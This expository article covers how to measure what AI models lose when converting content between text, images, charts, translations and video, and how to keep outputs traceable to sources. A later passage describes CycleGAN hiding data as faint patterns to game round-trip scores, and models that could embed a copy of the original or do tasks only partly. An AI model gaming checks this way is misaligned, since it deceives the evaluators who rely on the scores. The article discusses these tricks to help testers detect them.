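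Exact text also makes checking simpler. *InfoAgent* (2026) checks required phrases, numbers, dates and citations by exact matching, and uses a judge only for matters such as legibility and layout. If the required figure is "£40,000", exact matching rejects "£44,000" even though the two look similar.

### Objects that aren't in the picture

In the other direction, a model looks at a picture and writes a description. Early research concentrated on object hallucination, where the description mentions something that isn't in the picture. The standard measure was CHAIR, from 2018, which has two versions:

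CHAIR per object = objects mentioned that are absent ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

Suppose a photograph shows one worker beside a white truck at a test site, and a model writes, "Two workers stand beside a red truck. A dog lies next to a traffic cone, and a car waits at the gate." CHAIR matches the caption against a list of 80 everyday objects and their synonyms. The matches are a person, a truck, a dog and a car. The dog and the car are not in the photograph, so the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

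Four other errors don't affect the score. The second worker isn't counted because the photograph does contain a person, the truck's colour because it isn't an object, and the traffic cone and the gate because they aren't on the list.

POPE, from 2023, replaced captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half of the questions are about absent objects. In the hardest set, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside what is in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. Yes/no answers are easy to score, but they don't test what a model adds when it writes freely. A model may correctly answer that there is no dog and still mention one in a long caption.

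POPE scores no longer show much progress either. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, LLaVA-v1.5 (2023) scores 85.9 and Qwen3.5-9B (2026) scores 89.6. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, the same two models score 35.7 and 73.2. Newer models have become much better at understanding pictures, so a good POPE score is weak evidence about the quality of their captions.

It is better to check a detailed caption claim by claim, as with text. The caption above has at least seven claims: two workers, a truck, its colour, a dog, a traffic cone, a car and a gate. Only the truck is right, so claim precision is 1 ÷ 7, or 0.14. Measuring coverage again requires a list of what the reader has to learn from the picture.

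Longer answers about images still contain many errors by this stricter standard, according to December 2025 results from the FACTS image test. However, that test also requires knowledge that isn't in the picture.

### Getting data back out of charts and scans

Charts are a special case because the reader usually wants the numbers. Models can reproduce the look of a chart without getting its values right. *ChartAnchor* (2025) has models turn pictures of charts back into code. In one example, every model recovered all the values of a pie chart. In another, Qwen2.5-VL-32B came close to the original but gave uniform values for 2015 that differed from the real data, an error someone glancing at the two charts could easily miss.

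*Chart2SVG* (2026) tests a larger set of charts. The best numerical accuracy of any trained model was 0.22 for line charts, from the paper's own model, and 0.17 for pie charts, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer current. Results this low are still a good reason to keep the data with every chart, because a model can only estimate the values from the picture.

Reading printed text works much better. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in photographs, documents and handwriting, LLaVA-v1.5 scored 31.8 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.4. But even a model that reads each figure correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 40% chance of making at least one error in a scanned budget with 50 figures. Users can check the figures by comparing the sum of the rows with the printed total, but a program should do the addition rather than the model that read the scan.

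Text can also look right without being usable. *DrawAI* (2026) tests how well models rebuild a flat image as an editable file. For text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.7 for appearance but 67.0 for editability, because it didn't reliably store the words as text. A search for "£40,000" in such a file might find nothing even though the amount is visible on the page.

### The launch email as an infographic

Suppose the company wants a one-page infographic of the launch email for its finance team, which needs all eight claims. An image model produces a page with these parts:

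- The title "Launch moves to 19 May", above a timeline on which 12 May has the label "Old date" and a line through it.
- The heading "Faults at 2 of 5 test sites", above six building icons, two of them red. An arrow labelled "Reason for new date" leads from the icons to 19 May.
- A picture of the label with the caption "Not yet approved by Legal".
- A box with the text "Approval after 15 May? Online only".
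- The text "Budget unchanged: £40,000", next to two bars labelled "Before" and "Now". The second bar is taller.
- A green tick in the corner with the words "Repairs complete".

The eight questions follow the rules Tang and colleagues used. Each question makes sense on its own, and someone can answer it just by looking at the picture. Anything unclear counts as "no".

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
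| Does the infographic give 19 May as the new launch date? | Yes |
| Does it mark 12 May as the old launch date? | Yes |
| Are there exactly five test-site icons? | No, there are six |
| Are exactly two test-site icons marked as faulty? | Yes |
| Does it present the faults as the reason for the new date? | Yes |
| Does it state that Legal has not yet approved the new label? | Yes |
| Does it state that the launch will "probably" be online only if approval comes after 15 May? | No, "probably" is missing |
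| Does it state that the budget stays at £40,000? | Yes |

The score is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the infographic fails as a whole. The wording of the third question matters because a judge asked "Does the infographic show five test sites?" could read the heading and answer "yes" without counting the icons.

The questions miss two serious errors. The first is that the bars suggest the budget has grown. A question about proportions, such as "Are the two budget bars the same height?", would catch this. The second is the claim "Repairs complete". The email doesn't mention any repairs, so no question written from it would catch that claim.

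A second check therefore has to start from the picture. The checker lists every piece of text in the picture, along with any icons and symbols that a viewer would take as facts from the email, and looks for each one in the email. The green tick and its caption fail this check. The shape of the building icons can stay, because the picture had to give them some shape. *InfoAgent* instructs its judge to treat extra content as neutral unless it is misleading, off-topic, contradictory or hard to read. That is too lenient here, because "Repairs complete" looks on-topic and a judge might not notice that it misleads.

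The model that drew the picture can help with both checks. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that models that can both read and draw images often recognise errors they can't avoid when drawing. But the finance team's copy still needs a human check, because one wrong amount is enough to mislead the team.

Another option is to generate several versions and choose the best. About half of Nano Banana Pro's attempts are fully correct. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of four is correct is 1 − 0.51⁴, or 93%. In practice the chance is lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same difficult task. Someone also has to check up to four pages to find the correct one.

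A short program can produce this infographic without an image model. It can draw five icons, colour two of them, make both budget bars the same height and print the sentences exactly as the team approved them. If the budget changes, someone can edit one number and rerun the program, and the other panels will stay as they were.

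## Measuring loss over repeated conversions

Content often goes through more than one conversion, such as from a launch email to a report, then to slides, then to a podcast. Each version can look faithful to the one before it, even if the podcast has drifted a long way from the email. To measure drift, a tester has to compare every version with the original, but each format needs different checks, and the scores aren't comparable. A round trip avoids this problem by converting the content back to its original format, so the tester always compares two versions in the same format.

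### The original as the answer key

This method comes from machine translation, where testers translate a text into another language and back. Suppose a model receives an organisation's ledger and the instruction "split this ledger into one file per expense category". In a new session, with no memory of the first, it receives the files and the instruction "merge these into one ledger in date order". The score is the similarity between the original ledger and the merged one, where 1 means nothing of substance has changed. Nobody has to write a correct version of the split files, because the test never scores them.

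A perfect round trip reproduces the original ledger, so the tester can follow it with another that uses a different conversion. After each one, the tester compares the result with the original. Comparing it only with the previous result would hide drift, because each small change would look harmless on its own.

The conversion has to be reversible. Sorting a report's sections alphabetically loses their original order, but it becomes reversible if the model also has to save that order in a separate file. A summary can't be made reversible this way without saving everything it leaves out.

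The test also needs a good measure of similarity. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses a separate one for each of 52 kinds of document. For recipes, a program extracts and compares the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. General-purpose measures did much worse. When the two documents were of similar length, ratings by GPT 5.4 had a correlation of only 0.47 with these specialised scores.

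### Twenty steps with 52 kinds of document

Laban and colleagues' benchmark, DELEGATE-52 (April 2026), covers documents as different as Python code, accounts, subtitles, recipes and descriptions of crystals. All are real documents from the web, mostly a few pages long, and each comes with 5 to 10 reversible tasks. Some tasks convert the format, such as rewriting a ledger for another accounting program, while others split, sort or reorganise the content. The model also receives related files that it doesn't need, as it might in an office.

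The researchers tested 19 models on ten round trips, or 20 steps, per document. The three best models finished with average scores of 80.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1% (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 71.5% (GPT 5.4), an average loss of about 25%. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50%. These percentages are weighted scores, so a loss of 25% doesn't mean a quarter of the sentences were wrong.

Python code came through almost intact, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98% of it after 20 steps. No other kind of document reached that level with most models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it for 11 of the 52 kinds of document. In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT 5.2, repetitive and highly structured documents came back in better condition than ordinary prose, which makes up most of what people want to convert, such as emails, minutes and reports.

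Average scores fell smoothly, but most of the loss came from round trips in which a document suddenly lost 10 points or more. These drops accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. By the end, 55% of GPT 5.4's documents had dropped this sharply at least once, compared with 38% of Gemini's. A few good results in a row are therefore weak evidence that the next conversion won't cause a large loss.

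The kind of damage also differed between models. Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ledger entries before and after, and classed any shortfall as deletion and the remaining loss as corruption. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Corruption is harder to notice because the document stays about the same length. However, if a model drops one entry and invents another, the total doesn't change, so this method records the dropped entry as corruption.

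Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average, even though a model that can run code doesn't have to retype a whole document to change part of it. The models had to process two to five times as much input, and they still wrote out many of the files themselves instead of using code. The two newest models, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2, used code the most and lost only about 3 points each (GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%), while the two older ones lost 8 to 9, so a newer model with better tools could well give a different result.

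Longer documents lost more, and the gap grew with every step. These are GPT 5.4's scores at three document lengths:

| Document length | After 2 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

This part of the study used only five kinds of document, and some scores didn't fit the trend of longer documents scoring lower. After two steps, the 6,000-token documents scored 98.7%, better than the shortest ones. The trend is much clearer after 20 steps. Irrelevant files also lowered scores. GPT 5.4 finished at 71.5% with them and 77.8% without them. Someone converting a long report can therefore work one chapter at a time, as long as no chapter depends on another, and leave out files the model doesn't need.

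The researchers responded to discussion of the paper by clarifying its scope in May 2026, in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the work as a controlled test of how well information survives, and as part of an effort to understand why strong benchmark results don't always carry over to real tasks. The 25% figure is not a forecast for office work, where people rarely reverse every change and usually look at a document at some point in 20 steps.

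Newer models have replaced all three leaders, but no scores for them seem to have been published. They probably do better, given that GPT 4o finished at 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o, finished at 71.5%.

### Why the losses don't simply multiply

A natural way to predict drift is to assume that every round trip keeps the same share of what is left. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after the first round trip, so after ten it should keep

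0.943¹⁰ = 0.556, or 55.6%.

It actually kept 71.5%. Simple compounding was too pessimistic for the other leading models as well:

| Model | After one round trip | After ten, if losses compounded | After ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |

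One reason is that an average combines documents that hardly change with documents that lose a lot. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% of their content in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten, the first half is still at 100% and the second half is at 29.8%, so the average is 64.9%. The average loss slows down even though no document loses content more slowly. Something like this must be happening in DELEGATE-52, since Python files survive almost intact and 45% of GPT 5.4's documents never had a sudden drop.

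Another reason is that most documents came with fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips reused earlier ones. To test the effect of this repetition, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single task ten times. It finished at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% for the same documents with varied tasks. Once a model has rounded the amounts in a ledger, for example, rounding them again does no further damage.

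Repetition can't explain all of the slowing, because every document had at least five tasks, so the first five round trips were all different. GPT 5.4 scored 79.4% after those five, above the 74.6% that compounding predicts. But repetition probably explains a good part of the drop in average loss per round trip, from 4.5% in the first five to 2.1% in the last five. A chain from email to report to slides to podcast involves a new task every time, so it more closely resembles the first five.

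Earlier damage to a document can also prevent later damage. For example, once a model has deleted the reimbursements from a ledger, it can't follow an instruction to sort them by recipient. In the worst-scoring round trips, earlier errors made the instructions for about 8% of steps impossible to carry out.

The loss continues even as it slows. In an extended run of 100 steps, GPT 5.4 scored 72.9% after 20 steps, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% at the end. If the loss had compounded, the final score would have been about 5%.

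A single round trip is a poor basis for choosing a model for a long chain. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip, but Kimi was nearly 16 points ahead by the end of the chain. The test chain should be about as long as the planned one, and its tasks should vary as much.

### A hundred translations there and back

Translation is the classic round-trip test because it is supposed to keep all of the content. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times in a row. They used 150 texts each from news articles, film scripts and books, and six intermediate languages. After each round trip, a judge measured the claim precision of the new English version against the original.

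Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated one news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion.

The figure 50,000 remained through all 100 round trips, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A check that only searched for the source's numbers would have passed every version, apart from the currency.

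French, German and Dutch preserved the facts best, and Thai preserved them worst. With Llama, claim precision in the news articles fell by an average of 0.004 per round trip for French and 0.018 for Thai. With Mistral 7B, it fell by 0.007 for French and 0.038 for Thai. These averages help to rank the languages, but they can't be multiplied by 100 to estimate the loss over 100 round trips, because 0.038 per trip would add up to 3.8 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

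Mohamed and colleagues expected that mixing two models in one chain would make the results worse, and with French it did, slightly. With Thai, the mixed chain did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, so replacing a weak model in some of the steps can help. A prompt that told the model to stay close to the text also reduced the distortion, as did a lower temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are).

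Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about current systems. The pattern probably generalizes better: a converter that handles one language or format poorly will lose the most content in steps that involve it, and a chain that avoids that language or format will lose less.

### From text to picture and back

A chain can also alternate between text and pictures. In the protocol from *The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a model draws a picture from a caption, describes the picture, draws a new picture from the description, and so on. Other chains start with a picture. Seven systems were tested on 400 captioned pictures. Six could both read and draw images, and the seventh combined a captioning model, LLaVA, with an image generator, SDXL.

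Mollah and colleagues sorted the losses they saw into six kinds:

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Position | The model ignores where a clock should be |
| Object | A baseball bat becomes a spoon |
| Style | A realistic picture becomes a cartoon |
| Number | Four clocks become a large number of clocks |
| Added content | A city appears around an empty road |
| Colour | A brown bus becomes yellow |

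To measure the overall loss, they turned the original and each later output into embeddings and computed how similar these were. If S(g) is the average similarity to the original at step g, and the chain has G steps, then

mean cumulative drift = (S(1) + S(2) + … + S(G)) ÷ G.

Despite its name, a higher score means less drift. The researchers calculated the score separately for each pairing of original and later output (text and text, text and picture, picture and text, picture and picture), then averaged the four.

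Averaging similarity over the steps also hides how fast it declines. A model with similarities of 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64 averages 0.67, and so does a model with 0.80, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.56, which starts higher but loses content much faster. The second model is better for a single conversion and the first for a long chain, so a report should also give the score for each step.

BAGEL was the most stable system, with a similarity of about 0.65 between its last texts and the original caption. VILA-U's similarity fell below 0.40. As in DELEGATE-52, early results in a chain could be misleading. Janus 1.3B, one of the smaller models, did well on the first redrawn picture but badly on the last.

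The scores agreed with human rankings of the systems, with correlations stronger than −0.80 (negative because the best system has rank 1). But with only seven systems, a correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.97, ignoring the sign. People also ranked only the results of single conversions. The agreement therefore suggests that the score can separate good systems from bad ones, but it doesn't show that people would see the same amount of drift over a chain of conversions. Like CLIPScore, the score is also weak on counts and positions, two of the six kinds of loss in the table.

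Repeated conversion can pull different starting content toward the same few results. Hintze and co-authors (2025) passed outputs back and forth between an image generator and a captioning model in 700 runs, and the pictures settled on just 12 motifs, such as lighthouses in a storm. Someone who knew only the final motif could at most sort the starting texts into 12 groups. A drift curve may therefore flatten out because the system is preserving the content, or because it has lost the original content and settled on a stock scene.

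### One model or two specialists

*Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?* (Chung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tests the plausible idea that a model that both reads and draws pictures should be best at interpreting its own pictures. It uses a set of 1,000 pictures called ACON, for which people wrote a detailed caption and ten yes/no questions per picture. The researchers ran single round trips with every combination of four all-round models and four specialists, two for captions and two for drawing. The score is the share of questions answered correctly after the round trip.

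| Round trip | Best combination | Best all-round model on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Picture to text to picture | Qwen2VL describes, VILA-U draws: 63.4% | VILA-U: 62.2% |
| Text to picture to text | Flux draws, Qwen2VL describes: 66.9% | Seed-X: 61.5% |

No all-round model was the best choice on its own in either direction. But when Seed-X or VILA-U did the first conversion, the same model was the best choice for the second. This is only weak evidence that VILA-U draws better from its own descriptions, because its pictures also scored well when other models wrote the descriptions. The other two all-round models showed no consistent advantage when paired with themselves.

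All of these scores are low, since random guessing would get 50%. But the questions were deliberately hard, with half of them targeting differences between the original picture and an earlier attempt to recreate it.

Chung and colleagues also edited the intermediate text or picture before converting it back, much as a user might correct a script before a system renders the video. Most of the all-round models performed consistently when converting their own edited output, but again, pairing a model with a different one sometimes worked better, so there is no strong reason to use a single model for the whole pipeline.

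UniCycle, a similar test by Han and colleagues, replaces the free description with questions. The model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about its own picture, and a judge compares the answers with the prompt. This avoids a weakness of caption chains, where the description can omit a detail that is in the picture. In the strict version, a model passes a prompt only if every answer is right. BAGEL passed 36.6% of the prompts, Show-o2 36.1% and Janus-Pro 9.9%. UniCorn, a version of BAGEL that the researchers trained further on its own output, passed 46.5%.

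These tests mostly used open models from 2024 and 2025. *LatentUMM* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) still found that drift grew over repeated conversions, but its main models, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro, belong to the same generation.

A small experiment by Laban and colleagues includes the newest image models in these chain tests. It tested nine image editors on six photographs, with tasks such as "replace chicken with salmon" and its reverse. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored highest after one round trip, at 63.2%, but fell to 30.0% after ten, slightly behind Gemini 3.1 Flash Image at 30.4%. The researchers conclude that image editors degrade documents far more than language models do.

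That comparison is unfair to the image editors. Once the salmon has replaced the chicken, the picture no longer shows what the original chicken looked like, and by the data processing inequality no later step can recover that information. Even a perfect editor would have to draw a different chicken, and the score, which is based on structure, colours and pixels, counts the difference as a loss. In the text tasks, the model could save such details in a separate file.

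### What a round trip cannot show

Suppose a model turns the launch email into a spreadsheet for a colleague in Dublin, with the budget in euros, and another call turns the spreadsheet back into an email. If a pound is worth €1.15, the budget should be €46,000.

| Content of the email | Spreadsheet | Email that comes back | Result of the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New date, 19 May | 19 May | 19 May | Pass |
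| Probably online only after a late approval | Online only after a late approval | "We will launch online only" after a late approval | Fail |
| Faults caused the delay | "Reason: faults" | The reason is missing | Fail |
| Budget of £40,000 | €42,000 | £40,000 | Pass |

A round trip combines the errors of both directions, so its result doesn't show whether the spreadsheet was wrong or the model lost the reason when converting a correct spreadsheet back. The second failure doesn't matter to a colleague who only needs the spreadsheet. GPT 5.4's 94.3% therefore doesn't measure how much a single conversion loses. If both directions are equally good, each keeps about 97%, but all of the loss could also come from one of them.

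The budget error is more dangerous because the test did not detect it. The model used an outdated rate of €1.05 in both directions, so the errors cancelled out and the colleague received a wrong figure. Laban and colleagues argue that such cancellation is improbable because models make random errors. That is true of copying slips, but a model that is wrong about an exchange rate, an abbreviation or a technical term will often make the same mistake in both directions. The tasks in their study also leave less room for this kind of error because they are specified more precisely than most people's requests.

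Additions can vanish in the same way. If an image model draws smoke over the test sites and the model that describes the picture doesn't mention it, the final text won't show the addition. Harmless additions can also lower the score. A picture has to show a door in some colour, for example, and the description may include that colour even though the source text didn't.

A model can even get a perfect score by doing nothing, since an unchanged document matches the original. Laban and colleagues used a judge to check more than 12,000 steps and found that the models had at least partly attempted the task in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% of the steps, though, the models did only part of the task, which makes the reverse conversion easier and probably raises the scores a little. Memory could raise them further, because the documents come from the web and a model may have seen some of them in training.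 It could then restore from memory a passage that was lost in the conversion.

Information can also travel in a form that people can't see. In 2017, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler examined CycleGAN, an image system whose training rewards it for successful round trips. The system turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. The restored photographs contained details that the maps didn't appear to show, such as dark spots on a roof, because the system had hidden them in the maps as faint patterns. These patterns improve the round trip score without making the maps any better for the people who use them.

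That system had learned the trick because its training rewarded it. The training of ordinary language models has rewarded it less, but simpler versions are easy to imagine. For example, a system could store the whole launch email in a video's file description. The email would come back word for word, even if a viewer of the video learned nothing about the label. Laban and colleagues warn that a model trained on their benchmark could similarly learn to include a copy of the original in its output. A tester should therefore pass on only what the audience will see or hear, such as the rendered page or the recorded sound, with hidden text and file descriptions removed. Faint patterns in a picture are harder to remove, though saving it at a lower quality may destroy some of them.

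### When to use one

A round trip suits conversions that should keep everything, such as moving records between file formats, turning tables into structured data or translating. It is most useful for comparing several models on hundreds of documents without prepared correct answers, or for checking whether a new version of a model is worse than the previous one. Using the same model for every return step makes the comparison fairer, because score differences then come mainly from the outward step. The scores still include the return step's errors, so they shouldn't be used as estimates of quality.

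For most office conversions, comparing the result directly with the source is better than converting it back. A sales brief that leaves out the budget would fail a round trip, even though the sales staff don't need the budget. A checker with a list of graded claims can also identify which losses would do harm, which the return step can't show. And when people will act on the converted version, someone has to check that version, because the €42,000 is visible only there.

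A team can combine the two methods by running a round trip on a large batch, sorting the documents by score and comparing the worst ones directly with their sources. It should also compare a random sample of documents with perfect scores, since these could contain errors that cancelled out.

Measuring loss over a long chain requires comparing the last version directly with the original source. Making each version directly from that source often avoids the chain. If each conversion of the launch email keeps 97% of the content and the losses compound, the fourth version in a chain keeps 0.97⁴, or about 89%, though the measured chains suggest that this estimate may be somewhat pessimistic. If the report, slides, podcast and video instead each come directly from the email, each keeps 97%, and an error in the report can't spread to the other three.

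## Keeping the converted version checkable against its source

If a regional sales manager doubts a line in a launch video made from an email, she can check it in a minute by opening the email. This works because the email still exists, the sentence behind the line is easy to find, and two short sentences are easy to compare. Many conversions don't meet all three conditions. Transcription software may have discarded the recording, podcast listeners may be unable to tell which page a remark came from, or a model comparing a picture with a document may miscount what is in the picture.

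### Whether the source still exists

Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports from body-camera audio, is a well-documented case of missing records. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported from police records and Axon's manuals that the software saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Once an officer had edited the text, copied it into the report and closed the window, the draft was gone. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed a statement about reviewing it, but not which sentences came from the software.

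If a police report that began as an AI draft gave the wrong street, nobody could find out afterwards whether the software or the officer had written it. Some departments couldn't even list which reports began that way. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it requires a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One".

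EFF opposes the use of AI for police reports, but its strongest evidence comes from Axon, which makes Draft One. A senior product manager at Axon told a roundtable that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and their attorneys. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor don't have to keep every draft either. But unlike a word processor, Draft One writes some of the sentences, so a court may need to know which came from the officer and which from the software.

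California has since required police agencies to keep the first draft of any report that AI wrote fully or partly, for as long as they keep the report itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, also requires agencies to keep an audit trail that identifies the user and any footage behind the report. The report must disclose that AI wrote it fully or partly and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct.

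Axon responded with plans to add an option in December 2025 to retain original drafts. The option is off by default in Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (May 2026), so an agency in California has to switch it on.

| Record | Does SB 524 require it? | Does Draft One keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Yes, for as long as the report | Only with the option on |
| Edited versions before the final report | No | No |
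| Name of the user | Yes | Yes |
| Which footage the draft used | Yes | Yes |
| The footage itself | No, though other rules may | Depends on the agency's retention policy |
| Details the officer typed or dictated for the draft | No | No |

The last two rows show serious gaps for anyone who wants to check a report. The name of a video file is useless once the agency has deleted the file. And before writing, Draft One prompts the officer to type or dictate extra details, which it adds to the narrative but doesn't store. Suppose the draft contains "I smelled alcohol on his breath". Even with the full recording and the first draft, a later reader can't tell whether the officer supplied this or the model invented it, because the audit trail shows only that the officer added something.

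Another setting deletes saved drafts when the agency deletes the related evidence. An agency that keeps its reports longer than its footage has to leave this setting off, or it will lose drafts that the law requires it to keep.

The bill originally required police to keep every interim version of a report. In a statement to KVPR (2025), a California public radio station, a police association objected that this would burden short-staffed forces. Dropping the requirement seems reasonable, because comparing the first draft with the signed report shows what changed overall, though not when.

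A source can also exist but be unavailable to the person checking the draft. In Axon's system, people in a newly created role can read transcripts and use Draft One, but can't play the video until an administrator allows it. They could compare a draft with the transcript and still not notice that a line came from a television in the background, as in the frog report.

There seems to be no general rule on how long a clinic must keep the audio from a clinical scribe. Clinics have good reasons to delete it early, since a recorded consultation is extremely private and usually contains much more than the note. But without the audio, nobody can confirm that a scribe misheard a drug name, as one product in the scribe census apparently did. A sensible compromise would be to keep the audio until the clinician has signed the note and the patient has had a chance to read and dispute it.

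### Linking each part to a passage

Keeping the source helps little if a checker needs an hour to find the right passage. With a time stamp, such as 14:32 in a meeting recording, the checker can go straight to the relevant moment. Claim identifiers link parts that express the same thing differently. In the launch video, for example, the sentence, caption and picture that give the new date can all be labeled 2. If the intermediate script is saved, the checker can replace one hard comparison with two easier ones, first comparing the document with the script and then the script with the finished audio.

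Links to the source break easily. Cutting five seconds from a recording shifts every later time stamp, and revising a document may move a passage to a different page. Storing the exact words of the passage with each link is safer, because a program can then search for them and report if they have disappeared.

A link can also lead to a source that doesn't support the claim. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, measured how often this happens when AI search cites a video. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,109 questions about medicine, economics and general knowledge, and asked for claims supported by YouTube videos. They removed very short claims and those that cited several videos, which left 11,943. Three judges read each video's transcript, title, description and upload date and decided whether these supported the claim.

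| Judge | Unsupported claims, by subject | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% to 6.0% | Specific details that the video lacks |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7% to 6.5% | Specific details that the video lacks |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% to 18.7% | Overstated claims |

GPT-5.2 mostly flagged claims that were more certain or more sweeping than the video, as happens when a voiceover drops "probably". The other two models mostly flagged exact dates, names or figures they couldn't trace. Only a minority of the errors were outright contradictions. An invented date is hard to notice because precise details make a claim look better sourced.

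These judges had access only to text. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to recheck about 1,000 of the claims, half of them previously judged unsupported, with the videos as well. About 125 of the roughly 500 unsupported claims then counted as supported, so the rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

Newer models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the rates are dated. But someone who follows a citation to an hour-long video still has to find the right moment in it, and few people will. With a time stamp, the same check could take seconds.

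Google's podcast and video generator gives viewers even less help with checking. *Generate Video Overviews in NotebookLM* describes controls for playing and sharing a video and a way to view the custom prompt, but no links from a moment in the video to a passage in a source. To share a video by link, the owner must give recipients access to the full notebook, so they can presumably open the sources too, but a downloaded video file doesn't include the sources.

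NotebookLM's written answers do have citations, so a viewer with access to the notebook can copy a doubtful line into the chat and ask which passage supports it. The viewer should then read that passage, because a model asked to find support may cite text that resembles the line but doesn't support it.

### A record for the launch video

A short table can provide all these links for the launch video. This one covers the repaired version for the regional sales staff, with the claim numbers from the email and times based on 150 words a minute:

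| Part | Time | What viewers hear or see | Claims | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, voice | 0:00–0:04 | "The launch has moved from 12 May to 19 May." | 1, 2 | None |
| 1, caption | 0:00–0:04 | "New date: 19 May" | 2 | None |
| 1, picture | 0:00–0:04 | An arrow from 12 May to 19 May | 1, 2 | Size and colours of the page |
| 2, voice | 0:04–0:08 | "That's because two of our five test sites have reported faults." | 3, 4, 5 | None |
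| 2, caption | 0:04–0:08 | "Faults at 2 of 5 test sites" | 3, 4 | None |
| 2, picture | 0:04–0:08 | Five identical icons, two with a mark | 3, 4 | Shape of the icons; which two have the mark |
| 3, voice | 0:08–0:12 | "Legal has not yet approved the new label." | 6 | None |
| 3, caption | 0:08–0:12 | "Not yet approved by Legal" | 6 | None |
| 3, picture | 0:08–0:12 | A blank label | None | Shape and colour of the label |
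| 4, voice | 0:12–0:17 | "If approval comes after 15 May, we will probably launch online only." | 7 | None |
| 4, caption | 0:12–0:17 | The same sentence in full | 7 | None |

A checker can compare each table row with its claims in the email, then look for each of the email's claims in the table. Claim 8, the budget, is missing on purpose, and the record should include this decision so that nobody mistakes it for an oversight.

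The record also makes corrections easier. If the launch moves again, a search for claim 2 finds all three parts that have to change.

A model can fill in the table, but it can get the links wrong, as the AI search did with its videos, so someone still has to check eleven short links, which takes a few minutes. The record belongs in the same folder as the email, the final script, a transcript of the finished audio and the image prompts. The record should also name the models and the person who approved the video.

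### Whether a model can compare the two media

With good links, checking becomes a series of small comparisons. Leaving these to a model is risky because its answer can depend on the medium. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called REST, which gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. The models also had to transcribe the picture. The main results cover only questions that a model transcribed perfectly, so misread words can't explain the differences between its answers.

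Consistency here means the share of questions to which a model gave the same answer in all three forms. It ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Of the questions GPT-5-mini solved in at least one form, it failed 8.7% in another. Most models did better with text. GPT-4o-mini, for example, correctly answered 84.4% of one set of exam questions when they were presented as text and 77.0% when they were presented as pictures.

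A harder version, REST+, varied the font, resolution and colour of the text in the pictures. InternVL3-14B had the highest consistency, at 72.1%. Resolution and colour affected the results, but font didn't. Telling models to transcribe the picture before answering helped some and made others worse.

Many of the 15 models are small, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably do better. Still, a judge may reach a different verdict on a scanned contract than on its text. Before using a judge on scans, a team can give it 20 documents in both forms and compare the verdicts.

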